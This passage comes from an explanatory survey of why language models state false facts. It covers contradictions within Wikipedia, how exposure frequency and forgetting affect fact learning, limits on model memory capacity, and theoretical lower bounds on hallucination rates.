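The summaries give another reason to be cautious about blaming errors on missing knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements from the models that did best at summarizing. In 83 of them, the model had misstated the article in its prompt, typically by attaching the wrong person or action to an event. The other 17 added information from outside the article, and 11 of those came from OLMo. Since these models got facts wrong even with the correct text in the prompt, adding more correct text to the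 training data is unlikely to remove every error.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Type B errors require false statements in the training text, and Wikipedia contains some. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many facts in English Wikipedia contradict something elsewhere in it. According to one article, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dated the creation of the title to 1492, which would have made him a duke in the year he was born.

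Contradictions like this are hard to find because the two statements are on different pages. Semnani and colleagues built a program, CLAIRE, in which a language model takes a fact, searches Wikipedia for related passages, and uses what it finds to decide on the next search. They ran it on 700 random facts from a copy of Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent. For the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts.

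The estimate is a minimum for contradictions, since CLAIRE may have missed some. It doesn't measure how much of Wikipedia is false. When two statements contradict each other, one of them may well be right, so the share of these facts that are false could be closer to half. But the estimate leaves out mistakes that appear only once or that every article repeats, because they don't contradict anything.

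History had the highest rate of contradictions, at 17.7 percent, while the rate for mathematics was 5.6 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the average of 3.3 percent for the whole encyclopedia, so the ranking of subjects is more informative than the rates themselves. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, 55 percent were about numbers. In many of those, the numbers differed by only one, and they were often years.

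Small numerical differences matter in closed-book tests because a typical question has a single short answer. Semnani and colleagues checked two datasets built from Wikipedia. In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have unique answers, 4.0 percent of the answers conflicted with another Wikipedia page. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, another page contradicted 7.3 percent of the claims marked as supported. A model that has learned the other page's version will be marked wrong on such questions.

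If 4 percent of a test's questions have two conflicting answers in Wikipedia, and a model gives the one the test rejects on half of them, these contradictions add 2 percentage points to its error rate. GPT-4o was wrong in 45 percent of its attempts on HalluLens's short questions, so contradictions can account for only a small part of its errors there. For a model that is wrong only a few percent of the time, they could account for much of the error.

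Nobody seems to have traced a model's wrong answer to one of these pairs of pages. The Châtellerault table shows that even a source developers favor contains false statements a model could learn. Whether a model repeats them presumably depends on how often the rest of the training text gives the right version.

### Later tests and newer models

*HALoGEN* covers only English prompts, but a later data set, *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), extends the comparison to other languages. The researchers took answers to factual questions and summaries of dialogues in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and had a language model insert one error into each. The error changed a name, changed a relation such as a cause or a date, or added an unsupported statement. Native speakers checked the results. Fourteen models then received the original and altered versions and had to identify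 the type of error.

GPT-4o did best, correctly identifying the type of error in 88.6 percent of the English answers and 71.6 percent of the Hindi summaries, but it had an advantage because it had also written the errors. Changed names were the easiest to identify. In the English answers, GPT-4o identified 96.1 percent of them, but only 74.4 percent of the added statements.

These figures measure how well models spot planted errors when they have the correct text for comparison. They don't show how often models hallucinate in each language, or why. A model that can tell that "the Stone Roses" has replaced "Oasis" when both versions are in the prompt may still give "the Stone Roses" when it answers a question itself. The lower scores in Hindi may also be partly due to the translation, which Google Translate produced and native speakers then reviewed.

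A more important question is whether all these findings still hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect, on a scale where 1 is the size in the original paper and 0 is no effect. They called a finding expired if its trend had fallen to 0.2 or less by September 2026. They found that 44 percent had expired and another 34 percent had weakened. The rest had persisted or, in three cases, grown stronger.

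Older findings about how often language models invent references no longer hold for some current models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. When ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, 55 percent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these two models rarely made up a citation, though some other models still do. Stephen Turner, who writes about the use of AI in science, interprets their results as showing that the rate of fake citations is at or near zero for the best current models (Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*).

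Newer models may have improved because they have learned more references, because they leave out references they are unsure of, or because they keep to famous works. The share of fake citations would fall in each case, so it does not show which of these happened. It also misses real references that do not support the claim, an error that Ravichander and colleagues did not measure either. Their test can count real references as fake, because it treats any title missing from an index of scholarly papers as invented. Their examples of hallucinated references include web pages from the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, which such an index might not list even if they exist.

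Other errors have lasted longer. Queen and Zou classify invented package names, hallucinations about niche subjects, and the reversal curse as weakened but still present.

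## How many times a fact must be seen before it is learned

Ravichander and colleagues found that models often make mistakes about facts that were in the training text. One possible reason is that the facts did not appear often enough. Each exposure changes the weights only slightly, and training on later text partly reverses the change.

### What one exposure does

To measure this effect, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used facts that no model could already know. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of invented things, modeled on Wikipedia articles. One is about the fortieth government of Mars, under a prime minister called Zorgon. They then took partly trained versions of OLMo, resumed pretraining on its usual text, and inserted the descriptions. Of these, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical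 wording, and 40 appeared ten times in different wordings. Repetitions were 100 training steps apart. (A step is one update of the weights, and each step here used about 4 million tokens of text.)

After each training step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of various test sentences. One sentence said that Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", and the ending tested was the last two words. The probability rose within a few steps of each exposure, then lost part of that gain before the next one, so the gains from repeated exposures added up. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the description, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several parts of the description.

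Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. If R(t) is the fraction of the gain in log probability that remains t steps after its peak, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

Partway through pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot copied sentences slightly faster when the wording of the description stayed the same than when it varied. The forgetting rate, a, was 0.25 with the same wording and 0.21 with varied wording. The logarithm in the formula is presumably to base 10, since part of the gain remained about 1,000 steps after the last exposure. With a = 0.21, the model loses 21 percent of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 21 percent between steps 100 and 1,000.

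Chang and colleagues infer that if each gain in a fact's probability vanishes before the model sees the fact again, the probability never builds up, however long training continues. They call the longest interval between appearances that still allows learning the learnability threshold. This is a hypothesis, because they extrapolated the point of complete loss from the fitted line and measured probabilities rather than answers to questions.

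The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than a 1-billion-parameter version did. More pretraining did not have the same effect, as a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained about as much per exposure as one trained on 170 billion. Models trained on more text know more facts, but Chang and colleagues think this is because more facts appear often enough in a larger collection to be learned, not because the model becomes better at learning them.

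### Knowledge and hallucinations appear together

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch to study how the ability to recall facts develops. The training text consisted of biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current location. The researchers generated the biographies from sentence templates, which produced sentences such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." Their standard model had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. To check that it had learned facts and not just memorized sentences, they tested it on each person's facts using wordings that were not used for that person in training.

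The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers were possible and how common each one was. If there were 100 equally common fields of study, for example, it would give each a probability of about 1 percent, whoever the sentence was about. Its performance then stayed at that level for a long time. It began to connect particular people with particular facts only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

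Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the model's attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. To predict "Statistics", the model must use the name at the start of the sentence. Until the attention layers provide that connection, training spreads its corrections over irrelevant words. The researchers tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at different stages of training and imposing them on a new model as it trained. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau.

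The models began to hallucinate as soon as they learned about individuals. During the plateau before that, a model given an unfamiliar name spread its probability over all the possible answers, which is the best it can do without information about the person. Afterward, it made overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. A plausible explanation is that the mechanism for turning a name into an answer produces one for any name, even if the model has learned nothing about that person.

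A large commercial model has presumably passed this plateau long before pretraining ends, so the plateau is unlikely to explain a missing Wikipedia fact. The experiments in which some people appeared much more often than others are more relevant. In those, the plateau was shorter, but the model then took longer to learn about the people who appeared rarely. Real text has the same imbalance, with far more pages about Oasis than about Love and Money.

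### Recall rises with frequency

Two studies in 2023 established a link between how often a fact appears in training data and how well large models recall it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Mallen and colleagues, who introduced the PopQA question set, found that models were reliable only on popular subjects and needed to look up documents for the rest.

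A long document can mention two things without connecting them, and a subject's popularity is only a rough guide to how often the training text states a particular fact about it. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) came closer to counting exposures to the fact itself. They trained eight models, with four different designs and between 172 million and 432 million parameters, only on about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. For each test fact, they counted the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of it, such as "Boeing 747" and its manufacturer.

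The models chose the right answer 26 to 33 percent of the time for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89 percent of the time for more frequent facts. The larger models did better than smaller ones of the same design on the less frequent facts, but had no consistent advantage on the more frequent ones.

Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability of a right answer after x encounters with a fact:

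F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

A higher α means that the model learns more from each encounter. The best model, a 360-million-parameter version of the LLaMA design, had an α of 0.120. With that value, the curve predicts a 12 percent chance of a right answer with no encounters, 34 percent with 10, 49 percent with 100 and 62 percent with 1,000. Every tenfold increase in encounters removes roughly a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts. This model got 85 percent of the facts it had encountered more than 1,024 times right, while the curve predicts 71 percent even at 10,000 encounters.

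The counts are also rough. They include sentences that mention Boeing and the 747 without saying who built the plane, and they miss sentences that state the fact using a pronoun. The test was multiple choice, and the model's answer was the option that made the most probable sentence. Choosing among options is easier than producing a name without being given any, which partly explains the 12 percent at zero encounters.

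### Model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied much larger models but measured exposure less directly. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated checker, SourceVerify, compared 8,913 references with library databases. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy of detail and relevance to the topic. SourceVerify, which Smith co-founded, agreed with human reviewers on whether a reference was real in 94.4 percent of ratings.

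To estimate how well the training data covered a topic, they counted the scholarly works about it in OpenAlex, a public index. They then fitted this formula to the average score of each model on each topic:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the fitted values) and S is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid function σ rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 1. The table gives the formula's predicted scores for the most and least common topics discussed in the paper.

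| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The fit used 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in scores, and size alone explained 42 percent. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

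The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a rarer topic. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Either model would be far larger than any they tested, so scaling up is an expensive way to fix errors about obscure subjects.

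According to the formula, a tenfold increase in parameters makes up for a roughly 1,600-fold decrease in the number of works on a topic. The formula probably understates the effect of exposure, because a topic with more works also has more separate facts to learn, and S does not measure how often the training text repeats any one of them. The models also chose which references to give, so they could favor famous papers. Larger models could correctly cite less famous ones. Among the correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

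Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied individual papers instead of topics. GPT-4.1 produced 100 computer science references, of which 15 were fully correct, 68 named a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count. It changed most noticeably around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal and conference names, so a model can learn part of a reference well and still have to guess the rest.

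Those figures are citation counts, not the number of times each paper appeared in the training data. A much-cited paper also appears in blogs and course notes, which these counts leave out. Niimi counted the citations in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's training data ends, so some of them came too late to affect what the model learned.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, found one case where frequency did not have the expected effect. They asked models to answer questions from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, and from fictitious versions with the names, dates and numbers replaced. Models did better on the originals, which suggests that familiarity helped. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter thinking model, for example, got 80.9 percent right on the originals and 75.6 percent on the fictitious versions.

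If this advantage came from repeated exposure, it should be larger for articles whose names are more common in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in Olmo 3's training data and found no clear relationship with the size of the advantage. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This is weak evidence against the other studies, because the model was given the answer and did not need to recall it. The articles were also all about famous topics, so few of the names can have been rare. But the result shows that name counts poorly predict how much a model will benefit from knowing about a topic.

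### How much a model can store

Besides exposure, a model's fixed number of weights limits how much it can learn. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured this limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one birthplace from 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In the paper's invented biographies, the facts about each person total 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

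"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" describes models of up to about 500 million parameters trained on as many as 20 million biographies. It calculates how many bits per parameter each model must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 4 million people, if it did not also have to learn their names.

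The figure of 2 bits held for several model designs and for different kinds of facts. After training, developers often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 left the capacity almost unchanged, but going to 4 reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Compressing a model that far may therefore remove facts it had learned.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li think this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at fewer than 16 billion. They did not measure how much knowledge these 20.5 billion words contain, but their judgment implies less than 0.7 bits per word.

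*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports a far less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated in 2024 that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because Wikidata is different from Wikipedia and in some ways larger. But they differ by a factor of more than 100, which shows how uncertain it is that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold an encyclopedia.

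The main problem with the optimistic estimate is that real models do not train on Wikipedia alone. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, few of whom appeared even once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for these facts fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no filler. Filler that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

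If Wikipedia contains as much knowledge per word as the textbooks, it accounts for about 3 billion of the 14 billion bits. At 1 bit per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would have room for all of Wikipedia's knowledge. With the 20-fold loss, it would have room for 350 million bits, or about a ninth of that knowledge. The web is probably less harmful than random biographies, because many pages repeat the same facts. But Wikipedia made up only 4.5 percent of the first LLaMA models' training text, a smaller share than the useful biographies had in this experiment.

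When each useful biography began with a special marker, the capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could reduce the loss in the same way by putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

Newer models do not seem to store rare facts more efficiently. Li tested models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Among models of the same size, newer ones were not detectably more accurate. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a confidence interval that included zero. If efficiency at storing facts had improved as fast as efficiency on general benchmarks, the gain would have been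 about 1.3 points a month.

One of Li's filters may exaggerate the effect of size. It removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which discarded some of the evidence against that effect. The filter does not obviously affect the comparison between older and newer models of the same size. That comparison suggests most of the improvement on rare facts has come from building larger models.

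### An estimate for a minor Wikipedia fact

A rough calculation shows how a fact from Wikipedia compares with these thresholds. If Wikipedia states a fact w times, the model makes p passes over Wikipedia, and the rest of the training text states the fact c times, then

exposures = p × w + c

For the largest of the first LLaMA models, p was 2.45. The table's values of w and c for Washington, D.C., come from an illustration by Allen-Zhu and Li, which suggests that one pass over Wikipedia might provide 1,000 exposures to the US capital, and one pass over Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, a million. The other values of w and c are guesses.

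| Fact | Times stated in Wikipedia (w) | Times stated elsewhere (c) | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail in one sentence of one article | 1 | 0 | about 2 |
| Bobby Paterson played bass in Love and Money | 3 | 20 | about 27 |
| Oasis first played at the Boardwalk | 5 | 500 | about 510 |
| Washington, D.C. is the US capital | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1 million |

On these guesses, the model sees the fact about Paterson about 27 times. That is about a quarter of the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter, and less than 3 percent of the 1,000 at which they measured 2 bits. Extra passes over Wikipedia would not help much. With the same 20 mentions elsewhere, a developer would need about 27 passes over Wikipedia to reach 100 exposures. Olmo 3's 0.7 passes would lower the total only to about 22, because most of the exposures come from other pages.

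The spacing of the exposures matters too. Twenty-seven exposures spread evenly over LLaMA's 1.4 trillion training tokens would be about 52 billion tokens apart, or some 12,000 steps of the size that Chang and colleagues used. If their forgetting curve starts at the full gain after one step and continues that far, about 86 percent of the gain from each exposure would be gone before the next. If a detail had only two exposures, they would be hundreds of billions of tokens apart, and the gain from the first would probably have vanished before the second. Chang and colleagues measured the curve over only about 1,000 steps, so only the rough size of the effect is credible.

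This is also why results from small experiments may not carry over to large models. For a fact encountered 27 times, the curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted gives their best model a 41 percent chance of answering correctly. But those encounters all came during training on 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. In LLaMA's training, the same number of encounters would be spread over 280 times as much text, most of it about other things.

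None of these thresholds is a minimum number of exposures for learning a single fact. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store when it is near capacity, and a model with spare capacity can learn nearly everything from the same number of exposures. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest models in their experiments. Larger models also learn more from each exposure, and Calderon and colleagues found that leading models have encoded many rare facts that they fail to recall. A few dozen exposures may therefore be enough for a very large model, even if a small one needs more.

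## Why statistics and limited memory make some errors unavoidable

Experiments on exposure measure how well particular models learn facts. Several researchers have also proved lower limits on error that hold for any model that meets certain conditions, whatever its design. Some of these theorems concern facts so rare that many never appear in the training text. Others concern models with too little memory to store all the facts in their training text.

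### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts that nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is a post about a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. They call any plausible claim of this kind a factoid, whether it is true or false. Sums are not factoids, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

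Their main result rests on four assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training text is true.
- The documents are independent random samples from a source that doesn't change.
- False factoids vastly outnumber true ones.
- Among the factoids missing from the training text, none is more likely than another to be true, or to come up in future text.

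The result also depends on the model being calibrated in a special sense. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of factoids with a probability of about one in a million, their average frequency among the factoids in real text is also about one in a million. Some of them may be far more common, and others may never appear because they are false.

Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much real text concerns facts that are missing from the training text. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the other 999 don't cover that person. The next mention from the same source should therefore have about a 20 percent chance of concerning someone new.

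With a probability of at least 99 percent, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. If a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear once, and there are a million false factoids for every true one, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. In that case, at least 19 percent of the factoids a perfectly calibrated model produces are false.

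The bound is consistent with a model that never hallucinates because it only repeats its training text. Such a model assigns zero probability to the fifth of real text that concerns new facts, so its miscalibration is at least about 0.2, which lowers the bound to about zero.

The proof holds the training text fixed and treats the truth of any factoid missing from it as undecided. If 20 percent of real text concerns facts missing from the training text, a calibrated model gives about 20 percent of its probability to factoids it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

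Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a much higher limit under these conditions. They describe a nearly calibrated model that memorizes every fact in the training text and otherwise produces unseen factoids at random. It hallucinates at a rate no higher than MF, and it never makes a mistake about a fact in the training text, even one that appears only once. The facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many others are missing from the text.

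The bound depends heavily on the part of the fourth assumption about how common the unseen factoids are. Without it, the third term grows in proportion to n, rising from 0.0003 to 300 in the example. *Innovation* (2026), which adds further lower bounds, points out that this weaker version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen claims.

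### Generating and classifying

The 2023 bound works badly for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. That makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82, which is more than the 20 percent it is subtracted from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that does cover birthdays. The paper also reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

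Their argument starts with a classification test. Half the statements in the test come from valid text, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. A program must label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a pretrained model, also called a base model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

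err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the same model, used as a classifier, mislabels a statement. ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid".)
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares, the share of the model's own output and the share of real text that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

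If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a sensible model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. The classifier's only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

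The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

If the classifier rejects a true statement, the argument uses calibration. Suppose statements below the threshold make up 20 percent of real text. They also make up 20 percent of the model's output, give or take δ. True statements can account for very little of that, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20 percent consists of errors.

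Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a single factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, would reduce the training error. Training normally finds improvements that simple. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning.

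The argument also works for questions, with "I don't know" as an acceptable reply. Let sr be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If the right answers follow no pattern, then with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. With a billion examples and an sr of 20 percent, a calibrated model gets at least 18.9 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this off. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

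The 20 percent is a share of mentions, not of people. If 1,000 mentions cover 200 people once each and 100 people eight times each, two-thirds of the people appear only once, but sr is still 20 percent. The predicted error rate also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. On a test with one question about each person, a larger share of the questions would be about rarely mentioned people, so the error rate could be much higher.

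Kalai and colleagues apply a similar inequality to models that are too simple for the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from only the two before it. After "completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun that determines the answer came too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, even if the training text contains everything needed for the right answer.

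### A test with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often each fact appeared in training and measured how often models hallucinated. They trained simple models on records from the film database IMDb, with 10,000 training records per model. Each record listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and the models predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent.

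This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. A model that looks back only one item can join the start of one true record to the end of another and so invent a film, even when it has seen all the facts. When the number of records is fixed, more repetition also leaves fewer distinct facts to learn. The hallucination rate may have fallen because fewer facts were missing or because the models had less to remember.

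Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated. In one run with T5-Small, where 28 percent of the facts appeared once, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times for the last third of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40 percent, and the model remained about as accurate when asked for specific facts. Their explanation is that repetition made the model overconfident about some true facts, so it generated those more often and uncertain claims less often.

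Repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations in two versions of GPT-2, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10 percent. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. The theorem allows for these results because higher miscalibration lowers only the minimum hallucination rate, and a model can remain well above that minimum. GPT-2's design is closer than T5's to that of current assistants, so the 40 percent reduction is a poor guide to how repetition would affect those assistants.

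### When every fact is in the training text

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume that the training text contains every true fact and that all other claims are false. A model with enough memory could therefore be right about everything. They ask how a model with too little memory can best use what it has.

The problem resembles one that programmers solve with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items are on a list. The filter starts as a row of zeros. To add an item, a program calculates several positions from it and writes a 1 at each. To check an item, the program calculates its positions and accepts it if they all contain a 1. The program accepts every item on the list, but it also accepts some others because the items added earlier filled all their positions.

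If a filter accepts everything on the list and has b bits of memory per item, the lowest possible false-positive rate is about 2^(−b), provided that the list is a tiny part of all the possible items. At 10 bits per item, the rate is 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.1 percent. (An ordinary Bloom filter is less efficient and needs over 14 bits to reach that rate.)

Suppose there are a billion plausible claims, of which a million are true. The filter uses 10 bits per true claim, or 1.25 megabytes in total. It accepts all the true claims, but also 0.1 percent of the false ones, which is about a million. About half of the claims it accepts are therefore false.

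A program can store n true facts using a numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability q. It goes down the list until it finds a rule that accepts all n facts, which takes about (1/q)^n tries. It then stores only that rule's number, which takes about n × log₂(1/q) bits. Halving q, the false-positive rate, therefore adds one bit per fact. Guo and Li prove that no method can do better when true facts are a vanishing share of plausible claims.

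A language model can also express degrees of confidence. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited and the penalty is logarithmic, as it is in pretraining, the most efficient strategy is to give every true fact the same high confidence, rather than give middling confidence to facts the model only half remembers. This strategy also gives exactly that high confidence to a fraction q of the false claims, and zero to the rest. The fraction q depends only on the memory per fact, and at 10 bits it is again 1 in 1,024. No confidence threshold can remove these false claims without also removing the true facts.

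Guo and Li tested this with tiny models that learned to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some false strings as much confidence as true ones, as the theorem predicts. Models with one parameter per string stored about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Giving more weight to recognizing true strings made the models accept many more false ones. The researchers got similar results when they trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to recognize 10,000 invented ID numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Both tests measured the models' confidence in claims they were given, not how often an assistant states something false.

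Guo and Li also prove that the memory needed per fact to accept no false claims grows without limit, though slowly, as the number of plausible claims grows. Storing an exact list of a million true facts among a billion claims takes about 11.4 bits per fact, only slightly more than the 10 bits needed if a million false claims are also accepted. Each doubling of the number of claims adds about one bit per fact.

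### Compression and missing coverage

A closed-book question asks a model to produce an answer, not to judge a claim. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study this case and combine missing facts with limited memory in a single bound. They imagine N questions, each with K possible answers, one of which is right at random. The model sees the answers to M of the questions and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate on all N questions is then

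error ≥ (M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second part covers questions whose answers the model never saw, where it can only guess. The first part covers answers that it saw but could not store exactly. D(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per answer. It comes from rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon developed to find how much information a copy must contain to reach a given accuracy. For random answers, D is the solution of

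r = log₂K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1), where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Storing one of ten possible answers exactly takes log₂10, or 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 answers. If the model has seen the answers to 100 out of 200 questions, it has only 1.6 bits for each. The formula then gives an error rate of about 27.5 percent on the questions it has seen, and it gets 90 percent of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is about 59 percent, of which 45 points come from questions it hasn't seen and 14 from compression. Increasing the memory to 332 bits would eliminate only the 14 points from compression.

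The proof has two steps. A memory of B bits can hold at most B bits of information about the M answers, and Shannon's theory gives the lowest error rate possible with that much information. For the remaining questions, the memory holds no information about the answer, so even the best guess is right only one time in K.

The bound leaves out the memory needed to record which question each answer belongs to, so it underestimates that part of what a model must store. But it also treats facts as random, which real facts are not, and this overestimates the memory needed for the answers themselves. Someone who knows that a band formed in Manchester can guess its nationality, so one stored fact may answer several questions.

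A model with limited memory can train on more text without getting worse, since it can store some facts accurately and ignore others. But when Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B invented facts by training a small set of added weights, its error rate on facts it had seen rose as they taught it more. They took this as a sign of compression, because the set of added weights stayed the same size.

### Rules and facts compete for memory

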